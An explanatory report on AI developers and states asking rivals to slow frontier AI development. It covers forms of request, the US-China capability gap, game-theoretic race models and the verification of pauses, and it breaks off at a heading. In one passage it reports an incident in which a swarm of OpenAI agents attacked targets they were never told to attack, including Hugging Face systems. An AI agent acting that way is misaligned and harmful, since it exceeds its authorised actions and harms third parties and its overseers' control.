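# Requests to a rival to slow its frontier AI programme, and whether they succeed

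## What is asked of a rival, and what counts as success

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked his competitors to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for every company building the most capable AI systems to admit outside evaluators, for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek something similar with China. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors to respond.

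People have asked AI developers to slow down since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers. By the summer of 2026 it had support inside the laboratories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Whether asking a rival to slow down works depends a good deal on what exactly one party asks of the other.

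### What a developer could slow

Frontier training means training the most capable general AI models of the day. It takes very large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to make and run models. Competitors differ widely in how much they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a figure it marks as speculative. That is about 18 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from the same month.

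A limit on training runs, the obvious thing to ask of a rival, would not stop progress. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a treaty that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model, and points out that models would keep improving under the cap as data and algorithms got better.

A request can target research instead. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wants legislators to set speed limits that would keep this process from becoming complete.

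A developer could also finish a model and hold it back for some months of safety testing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company would grow as fast as before.

"Slow down" has no settled meaning, even among people who favour it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several possible meanings that the industry has yet to choose between: capability thresholds, compute allocation, and the split of a company's resources between serving current models and developing new ones. A rival can keep a commitment on any one of these while speeding up on another.

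### Why a rival's pace matters to the asker

A party that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios describes the leading American developers as coming round to a slowdown that no single laboratory can risk starting. Governments reason in much the same way. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump argued against a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The other worry is that a badly controlled system could do harm on a large scale, almost regardless of who owns it. Leicht and Singer observe that if a single major developer stayed outside an industry consensus, almost as much risk would remain as before.

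These motives lead to different requests. A party that fears for its place would be happy for its nearest competitor alone to slow down, while one that fears an accident has reason to slow down itself and to ask everyone capable of frontier training to do the same. The rival has to guess which motive is behind the request, and it often has grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, a competitor would have reason to hesitate.

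### Five forms of request

Most requests can be sorted by whether the asker also slows down and whether either side can check on the other (what the field calls verification).

| Form | What the asker does | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Carries on as before and offers nothing | None |
| Conditional offer | Promises to slow down if the rival does | Depends on the terms |
| Restraint first | Slows down, then invites the rival to follow | Not a condition |
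| Mutual restraint without checks | Slows down, as does the rival | None beyond what each side happens to see |
| Verified agreement | Slows down within agreed limits, as does the rival | Inspectors, monitoring equipment or resident evaluators |

An asker can open with a bare request, with a conditional offer, or by restraining itself first. An opening may lead to mutual restraint or a verified agreement, and a conditional offer can lead to either. The table leaves out the case in which the rival slows down under inspection but the asker does not slow down. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to this, since states without nuclear weapons accept inspections while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

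Real requests mix these forms. Amodei's approach to other American companies is partly restraint first, although admitting evaluators makes a later slowdown easier to check and is not itself a slowdown. He wants companies to limit progress together, with government help. With China, he wants governments to coordinate as far as they can, but he warns that compliance will be hard to verify. Anyone judging whether such a request succeeded has to specify which part of it they mean and which rival it was addressed to.

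Verifying an agreement also does not enforce it. Some proposals would give each party a key to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt the other's work. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, in which case states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification itself nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

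### Developers, states and threats

Two developers in one country are subject to the same government, which can turn their promises into law and punish whoever breaks them, though its antitrust law may forbid them to coordinate. States have no such authority above them, and they want to be able to withdraw from agreements. Finke's recommended treaty lets a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Only a government can make commitments for both itself and its companies. When American executives called for pacing, the reply came from China's foreign ministry, which dismissed the idea.

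A threat differs from a request because it adds a penalty for refusal. If the asker merely carries on with its own programme after a refusal, the rival is no worse off for having said no. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues for a threat. He thinks China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, so the United States should be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing.

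In practice, requests to cooperate and efforts to contain a rival arrive together. Amodei's September essay also urged governments to keep advanced chips from China and to hold a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* recounts. To Beijing, the essay reads as both an invitation to cooperate and a plan for containment. If China then slowed down, it would be hard to tell whether the request or the containment had caused it.

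### Five tests of success

A request to slow down can succeed in five senses:

1. The rival agrees.
2. The rival's behaviour changes.
3. The request caused the change.
4. The change lasts long enough to matter.
5. The asker does not end up worse off than if it had kept quiet.

Agreement is the easiest of these to observe and is worth the least. The heads of OpenAI and xAI both welcomed Amodei's essay, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed his plan. One of the replies was three words long. A request can also succeed without agreement, because a government can denounce it in public and still let its laboratories slow down in private.

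A rival can agree to a request to slow down without changing its behaviour. Suppose that in March a developer called Alder asks its competitor Birch to start no training run larger than its last one until September. Birch agrees, and both companies announce it. But Birch has just finished a large run, and the data centre for its next one does not open until October, so it has given up nothing. Through the summer its researchers improve their data and algorithms on the chips they already have, and in August Birch releases a stronger model on the date it had already planned. An outsider who counted large training runs would record six months of restraint, even though Birch did nothing differently because of the agreement.

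How long a slowdown needs to last depends on what the time is for. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. A six-week pause would be a real change in behaviour but almost useless for that purpose. Finke notes that if a limit has a known end date, developers who are confident it will lapse can spend the interval preparing a larger effort for the day after.

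The asker's own position should be compared with what it would have been without the request, since its lead might have shrunk anyway. Suppose an asker slows its programme by twelve months and its rival slows by three in return. The asker has changed its rival's behaviour but given up nine months of its lead. That is a bad result for a government that wanted to stay ahead, though it may be acceptable to one that wanted more time for safety work before anybody reached dangerous capabilities.

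### Why success is hard to measure

Many requests are made in private. A rival that agrees to one may prefer to present the decision as its own, so some successes go unrecorded. Failures go unrecorded too, because few people publicize a refusal. It's not obvious which omission is larger, so a success rate based on public requests could be too high or too low.

Timing is a worse problem, because askers tend to speak up when a yes looks likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three rivals in ten slow down of their own accord after a serious accident, against one in twenty in ordinary times. Suppose also that askers speak only after accidents, and that asking has no effect whatever. The record will still show requests succeeding 30% of the time, and asking will look six times as effective as silence. The quantity of interest is

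P(rival slows | asked) − P(rival slows | not asked),

with both probabilities taken in the same circumstances. The second one requires cases in which an accident happened and nobody asked, and those are scarce.

If OpenAI slowed down in autumn 2026, Amodei's request would be one of at least three possible causes, and probably not the first. Amodei wrote his essay partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had reason to find that alarming without a competitor's essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, more than six weeks before the essay appeared. When he endorsed the essay, he added that pacing had been a "primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express'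 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The employees' petition was also circulating.

### How large the American lead is

How much an asker risks depends on its lead, measured as the number of months the follower trails it in capability. Finke expects the incentives to sign an agreement to depend sensitively on this gap. The usual figure for the US lead over China is seven months, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023 on its index of model capability. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, though the newest models in Epoch's table date from December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's estimate, from late 2026, is six to seven months on public releases. Its author would add two more, because American developers often keep their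 best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

Sources disagree on whether the gap is widening. CAISI says it is. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap has stayed roughly constant on the independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The UK's AI Security Institute says the gap is narrowing. NDTV reports the institute's finding that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The institute tested cyber tasks, so its estimate does not carry over to general capability. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity, based on Stanford's AI Index.

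Impressions of how far Chinese models trail US ones can change within days. On 20 July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought that Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could narrow the gap within "weeks". Four days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a British and American test of hacking ability in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%.

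Some of the disagreement is about what to compare. Epoch AI also publishes a gap of four months since January 2026, which is easy to mistake for the American lead but is the gap between open-weight and closed models from any country. Months are also an awkward unit because models are released at intervals. One can date a follower's model by the nearest frontier model above it, by the nearest one below it, or by fitting smooth curves to both series. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting curves. Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an interval from about 141 to 147. OpenAI's o3-mini, ten months older, and its o3, seven and a half months older, both fall within that interval, so either would be a defensible match.

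For anyone considering asking a rival to slow down, the most useful number may be how far behind China would be if it could not follow the United States. Nobody can observe this, but ChinaTalk estimates it at 13 to 14 months. The estimate builds on work by the think tank IFP, which finds that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, wins back about half of that lead. ChinaTalk therefore considers it a mistake to subtract the length of a slowdown from the current lead. If American companies held back every new model for an extra six months, subtraction would leave a lead of one month, but ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay roughly the same because Chinese laboratories would have six months' fewer new models to learn from.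 Limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence on distillation is thin, and distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early signs show its new safeguards cutting the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

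## Game theory of asking a rival to stop

A government that knows how far ahead it is can estimate what it risks by slowing down, but it still has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory studies such choices, where each party's best move depends on the other's. Much of the disagreement about whether requests can work is about which of two simple games the AI race resembles.

### Two games

Two parties each choose between restraint and advancing. Suppose each gets 3 if both restrain themselves, 2 if both race, 4 for advancing alone and 1 for being the only one to stop. With the asker's payoff first in each cell, this is the prisoner's dilemma:

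| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Asker restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Asker advances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the asker thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to the asker, and advancing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Advancing is worth 1 more whatever p is, so even an asker who is certain that its rival will stop does better to carry on. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

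Now lower the payoff of advancing alone to 2.5, perhaps because a party that pushes on by itself may lose control of what it builds:

| Assurance game | Rival restrains itself | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Asker restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Asker advances | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Restraint is still worth 1 + 2p, but advancing is now worth only 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is the better choice when 1.5p is greater than 1, so the asker must think its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain itself. Theorists call this the assurance game, or the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria, because in either case neither party would gain by changing its own choice alone.

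In the prisoner's dilemma, a request that only improves the rival's opinion of the asker achieves nothing, because the rival would advance whatever it thought of the asker. The asker has to change the payoffs, for instance with a payment or a penalty. In the assurance game, the asker only has to raise the rival's confidence that the asker will also stop above two-thirds, which is easy if the rival starts at 60% and hard if it starts at 10%. If the payoff from advancing alone is T, the threshold is 1/(4 − T), so reducing T lowers the confidence required, to 40% at T = 1.5.

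### Whether talk can persuade

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without penalty and that an insincere speaker would make as readily as a sincere one. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin ask when such a statement can still be informative. They call a message self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to do what it said. "We will restrain ourselves" is self-committing in the assurance game, because a believed speaker faces a restrained rival and gets 3 by keeping its word but only 2.5 by breaking it. The message is not self-committing in the prisoner's dilemma, where a believed speaker would break its word to get 4.

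A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the rival to believe it only when it is true. Messages in the assurance game fail this test too. A speaker that secretly means to advance gets 2.5 if its rival stops and 2 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to stop and will send the same message as a sincere speaker. The game theorist Robert Aumann had raised this objection in 1990. Farrell and Rabin took it seriously but suspected that talk would help the stag hunters anyway.

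The objection applies strongly to AI, because almost any developer that intends to race would be pleased if its competitor stopped. Talk should work better for settling details, because if two parties already want to stop together, neither gains by misleading the other about the starting date or which training runs count.

### Fear, and signals that cost something

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), described how the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, even when none of them wants a fight. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Frontier AI looks close to that case, at least in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws to patch them can also find them to exploit them. In the assurance game, a state that would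 prefer mutual restraint keeps advancing because it puts p, the chance that its rival will hold back, below two-thirds, and the rival lowers its own p when it sees that state advance.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats the problem as one of hidden types. A state may have the payoffs of the assurance game and would keep a bargain, or it may have those of the prisoner's dilemma and would exploit one, and outsiders can't see which. A trustworthy state can show its type by a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating.

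A signal doesn't distinguish a sincere party from an insincere one just because sending it is burdensome. Suppose that the rival stops if it believes the signal, and that without a believed signal both sides race and get a payoff of 2 each. If sending the signal reduces any sender's payoff by the same amount k, a sincere party ends up with 3 − k and will send it as long as k is no more than 1. An insincere party ends up with 4 − k and will send it as long as k is no more than 2, so it is willing to send every signal that the sincere party would.

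The signal therefore has to lower the payoff more for a developer that plans to advance than for one that plans to hold back. Suppose a developer leases half of its training chips to outside customers for two years, on a contract it cannot break. If it intends to hold back, the lease lowers its payoff by only 0.3, because it had little use for those chips. If it intends to race ahead, the lease lowers its payoff by 2.3. The sincere developer signs because it gets 2.7, compared with 2 if it does not sign. The insincere one would get only 1.7, so it does not sign. A rival that can read the signed contract can therefore infer that the developer intends to hold back, which it could not have learned from a speech.

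By this standard, Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators was only a weak signal that it was willing to slow down, because a company that meant to keep racing could have admitted them too.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses signalling games to model a state that expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state wants to show that it would not use the advantage to override its rival's sovereignty, because a rival that feared this might attack first. The signal it sends beforehand partly determines what it would gain by exploiting its advantage, much as the lease reduces the gain from racing ahead. Because the promise is about how to use AI, the state could in principle make it without slowing down. But it would have to keep the promise when its rival is least able to punish a breach.

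### Conditional offers and repeated play

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

"We stop if you stop" is an easy offer to make, because the speaker gives up nothing until the rival stops, which it may expect never to happen. Two rivals can both make the offer while both keep advancing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speaker would not even want to keep the promise, because once the rival has stopped, continuing gives the speaker 4 and stopping gives it 3.

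A forfeit can make the promise binding. If each party posts a bond worth 1.5, which it loses if it advances after the other has stopped, the payoff of advancing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the assurance game. A law or an enforceable contract has the same effect. The offer also has to specify what counts as stopping, and someone has to be able to detect a breach, or nobody will know when the bond is due.

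Repeating the game can partly substitute for a bond. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes his computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning strategy was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d. Against tit for tat, a player that always shows restraint earns an average total of 3/(1 − d). A player that always advances earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 2d/(1 − d). In a single round, advancing is the better choice whatever a player believes the other will do, but in the repeated game constant restraint does at least as well as constant advancing when d is one half or more.

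George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), examined how far such reasoning applies to states that see each other's weapons programmes imperfectly. Under tit for tat, if one side mistakes restraint for an advance even once, it retaliates, the other side answers, and the two can go on retaliating though neither wanted to start.

The AI race may also end too soon for reciprocity to work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that invest in successive rounds. The game ends when one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can replace human thinking in most work. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and if mutual caution earns more along the way than mutual acceleration,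 the countries can sustain caution by threatening to accelerate permanently after a breach. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which to punish a breach. With the payoffs used in this section, reciprocity fails once the parties think the current round is more likely than not to be the last. In the RAND model, a large enough shared risk can still deter the countries from accelerating.

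### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work responds to. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, it also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. If that result held generally, a request for openness about capabilities could backfire.

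Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), compare races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known and public. They find that revealing capabilities discourages rivals who learn that they are far apart, which makes the race less dangerous, but spurs on rivals who learn that they are close. Races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

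Later models differ on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the difference comes from how they account for a disaster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone therefore loses, and safety falls to the lowest workable level. But the formula does not include a disaster, so this conclusion is largely built into it.

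*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a disaster in its model, but still finds that making the disaster more severe has no effect on when a player deploys AGI. A player who waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the expected damage is the same whether it deploys or waits, and cancels out of the decision. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

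In the one-round version of Abraham and colleagues' model, that reasoning is right or wrong depending on the rival. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the cautious one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

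(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game when c is the larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 1.6, and any shared cost above that is enough to make mutual caution stable. If the rival is already accelerating, though, both countries bear c whatever happens, and there is no reason to hold back. A race therefore remains an equilibrium however large the risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the AI race a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, racing to build it would also raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), written for RAND, finds that accumulating shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

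Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows how easy coordination becomes under favourable assumptions. Two firms develop a technology that could destroy the profits of both. Stopping is permanent, and each firm sees at once when the other stops. Eventually the danger of further development outweighs what a firm would gain by pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. From then on, either firm can safely stop first, because the other will see it and stop too. A request to stop therefore adds little in this model.

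Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. How much trust the firms need depends heavily on the stakes. With the paper's illustrative numbers, and still assuming that stops are visible at once, a firm does better to stop first if its rival has even a 5% chance of being rational. This is far below two-thirds, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The chance must be higher if stops take longer to detect.

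Their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume, and adds a safety threshold that advances steadily as research catches up. Disaster threatens only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard rate. The results below are for strategies that depend only on the current state of play:

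| Hazard of racing | With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and no lasting restraint |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, and no permanent race |

A request can help most between the two cutoffs, where both firms would prefer to pace but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

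### Leaders and followers

This section has so far mostly treated the two parties as interchangeable. But when a leader proposes that both stop today, the follower suspects a plan to preserve the leader's advantage, and when a follower proposes that the leader stop, the leader suspects an attempt to catch up. Either suspicion can be reasonable even when the proposal is sincere.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) formally models the follower's choice. Two states each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which means putting safety first, though one of them still eventually wins. In one case, the contest is winner-takes-all, there is little technological uncertainty, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. If the leader pauses, the follower has a 10% chance of winning if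 it also pauses and a 33% chance if it races.

With these numbers in their formulas, the leader would pause whatever the follower did once the leader judged a catastrophe about as bad as a safe win is good. The follower would join only if it judged a catastrophe about 3.7 times as bad. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In that range the follower will refuse to pause even if the leader is sincere and the two agree about the danger. Between equals, a mutual pause becomes stable when both judge a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but neither would pause against a racing rival until that multiple reached about 8.9. The exact multiples should be treated cautiously, because the 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers and the game has only one round.

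*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests what a leader might have to offer instead. In its pacing equilibrium, the follower never slows down while it is behind. The leader holds back until the follower catches up, and then they pace together. This works only if the leader can count on the follower to pace once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival who then keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. Even this 1.5% loss is enough to make the leader refuse to wait. The pattern fits Salib's view that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

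A leader that stops doesn't lose its position immediately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it gains less from the leader's work as the gap closes. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about distillation. But Gan took the 12 months from a published scenario and worked backwards to infer that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The 12-month figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not evidence that a real leader could stop for a year before being caught.

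### If a government would rather race

All of this assumes that both parties prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a government that expects to win and thinks the technology safe enough may prefer the race. Swapping the 3 and the 2 in the prisoner's dilemma represents this preference and produces the game theorists call Deadlock. Reassurance and reciprocity are useless in Deadlock because the rival does not want mutual restraint. Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" would be natural for a leader with that preference.

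*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the game depends on the probability of doom, q. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone gets a win worth W with probability 1 − q and a loss of D otherwise, so if its rival has paused, it does better to pause too when q exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, a level of risk that Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly accepted or exceeded. If losing the race is also half as bad as winning is good, the game is a deadlock below about 2.7%, with both sides preferring a race to a mutual pause. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7% and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

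The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure, with the payoffs of Deadlock in each round. Before any final disaster, two reckless players can expect 68 points each, compared with 59 for two careful ones. Mutual care is the better outcome only when recklessness carries a final risk above about 13%. The one-round game of Abraham and colleagues cannot represent Deadlock, because mutual acceleration is always worse than mutual caution by the full shared cost. Their repeated version can, because both countries prefer to race if mutual acceleration earns enough more than mutual caution in the rounds before AGI arrives. Treating the two one-round games as the only possibilities therefore assumes that the objection is wrong.

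Theory can't establish which game governments believe they are playing. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These are weak evidence of a government's willingness to stop. Most of the people who signed the letter or answered the polls do not set national policy, and the declaration did not commit anyone to slow down.

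An asker facing a rival in Deadlock has to change the rival's estimate of the danger before any other offer can be useful. The rival will give little weight to the asker's own warnings, since the asker would gain from being believed whether or not they were true. The rival has less reason to dismiss evidence of danger that it can reproduce on its own models.

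## Models of a monitored pause

Even if two governments agree about the danger, each still has to find out whether the other has stopped. Inspectors could check, but rivals have often refused to let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this refusal with a model of one state that might arm and another that would monitor it.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Arming is puzzling for the same reason that war is. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could in principle negotiate whatever outcome their arming would produce and save the expense. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory. Their own explanation has four steps:

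1. A state that has agreed not to arm may still gain by arming in secret, so a deal holds only if the chance of detection is high enough to make cheating a bad bet.
2. Sometimes spies and satellites provide that chance by themselves, and the deal needs no inspectors.
3. Otherwise the state has to open up, and inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.
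4. If they learn too much, the monitoring state does better by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state refuses.

A deal that relies on inspections therefore needs a level of access high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, and there may be no such level. If inspections exposed only cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, even where cheating was very tempting and the response to it slow.

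Coe and Vaynman test this on three rivalries. After 1996 Iraq kept obstructing inspections although it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never limited armies or air forces. Such limits would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

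The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, but the United States first had to drop its demand for access at any time and place, which its own policymakers had come to see as too risky at home. American negotiators proposed instead to put a sensor at a single factory, where it could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. A CIA estimate from 1951, quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, had already warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets.

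These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off between transparency and security arises where the stakes are high. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and the 40% is a share of spending rather than of failed negotiations. It is still unknown how many failed negotiations the trade-off explains.

### What inspectors could learn about an AI programme

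The article, which does not discuss AI, explains what makes the trade-off severe. Inspectors need more access when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to pass off as civilian, and that access is more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place.

A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but it is much harder to see what its chips are doing, since the same machines can train a new model or serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states want to limit a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Outsiders might be able to check a cap on the total number of chips, but the cap would restrict civilian uses too. Checking a limit on training alone would probably require a person or a device inside the building.

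An inspected site also holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the algorithms that produced them. Copying the weights gives a rival the model itself, whereas a rival that learns a missile's weak points still has to build something to exploit them. An inspection meant to keep a follower from catching up could therefore help it do so. The leader has more to lose from such copying, but a follower may also refuse inspection, for example to hide how few chips it has or where its rival could strike them.

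However, some of these secrets may already be unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. Observers generally put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable states. If a rival can already steal the weights, admitting inspectors exposes little more. The trade-off may therefore be mildest while security is poor, and better security could make a leader more reluctant to admit inspectors.

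Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspection to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring takes almost no resources, and the danger is what inspectors learn. Gan instead assumes that monitoring uses up resources but reveals no secrets. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower have both paused, and a breakout is a secret advance by either of them. Whether they would devote enough resources to monitoring to deter a breakout depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position.

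The follower progresses by doing its own research, at speed a, and by absorbing knowledge developed by the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap between them each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

To see why this matters, suppose the follower is six units behind and gains one unit a month while it keeps pace with the leader, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halted and the follower kept up that speed, it would catch up in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, and near the end the follower is moving at little more than 0.2. The whole journey takes about 12 months. In general, if the gap is G when the leader halts and research speed is constant, the catch-up time is

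(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

In Gan's full calibration, research accelerates as compute grows and models improve. The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is inferred from the assumed six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, and it is sensitive to the lead. In the constant-speed version, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

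A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead while doing very little capability research. In the calibration, it starts by using half its compute for this research, and it could cut that share to about 0.86% without the follower ever overtaking it. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it hardly any time to respond to a surprise.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

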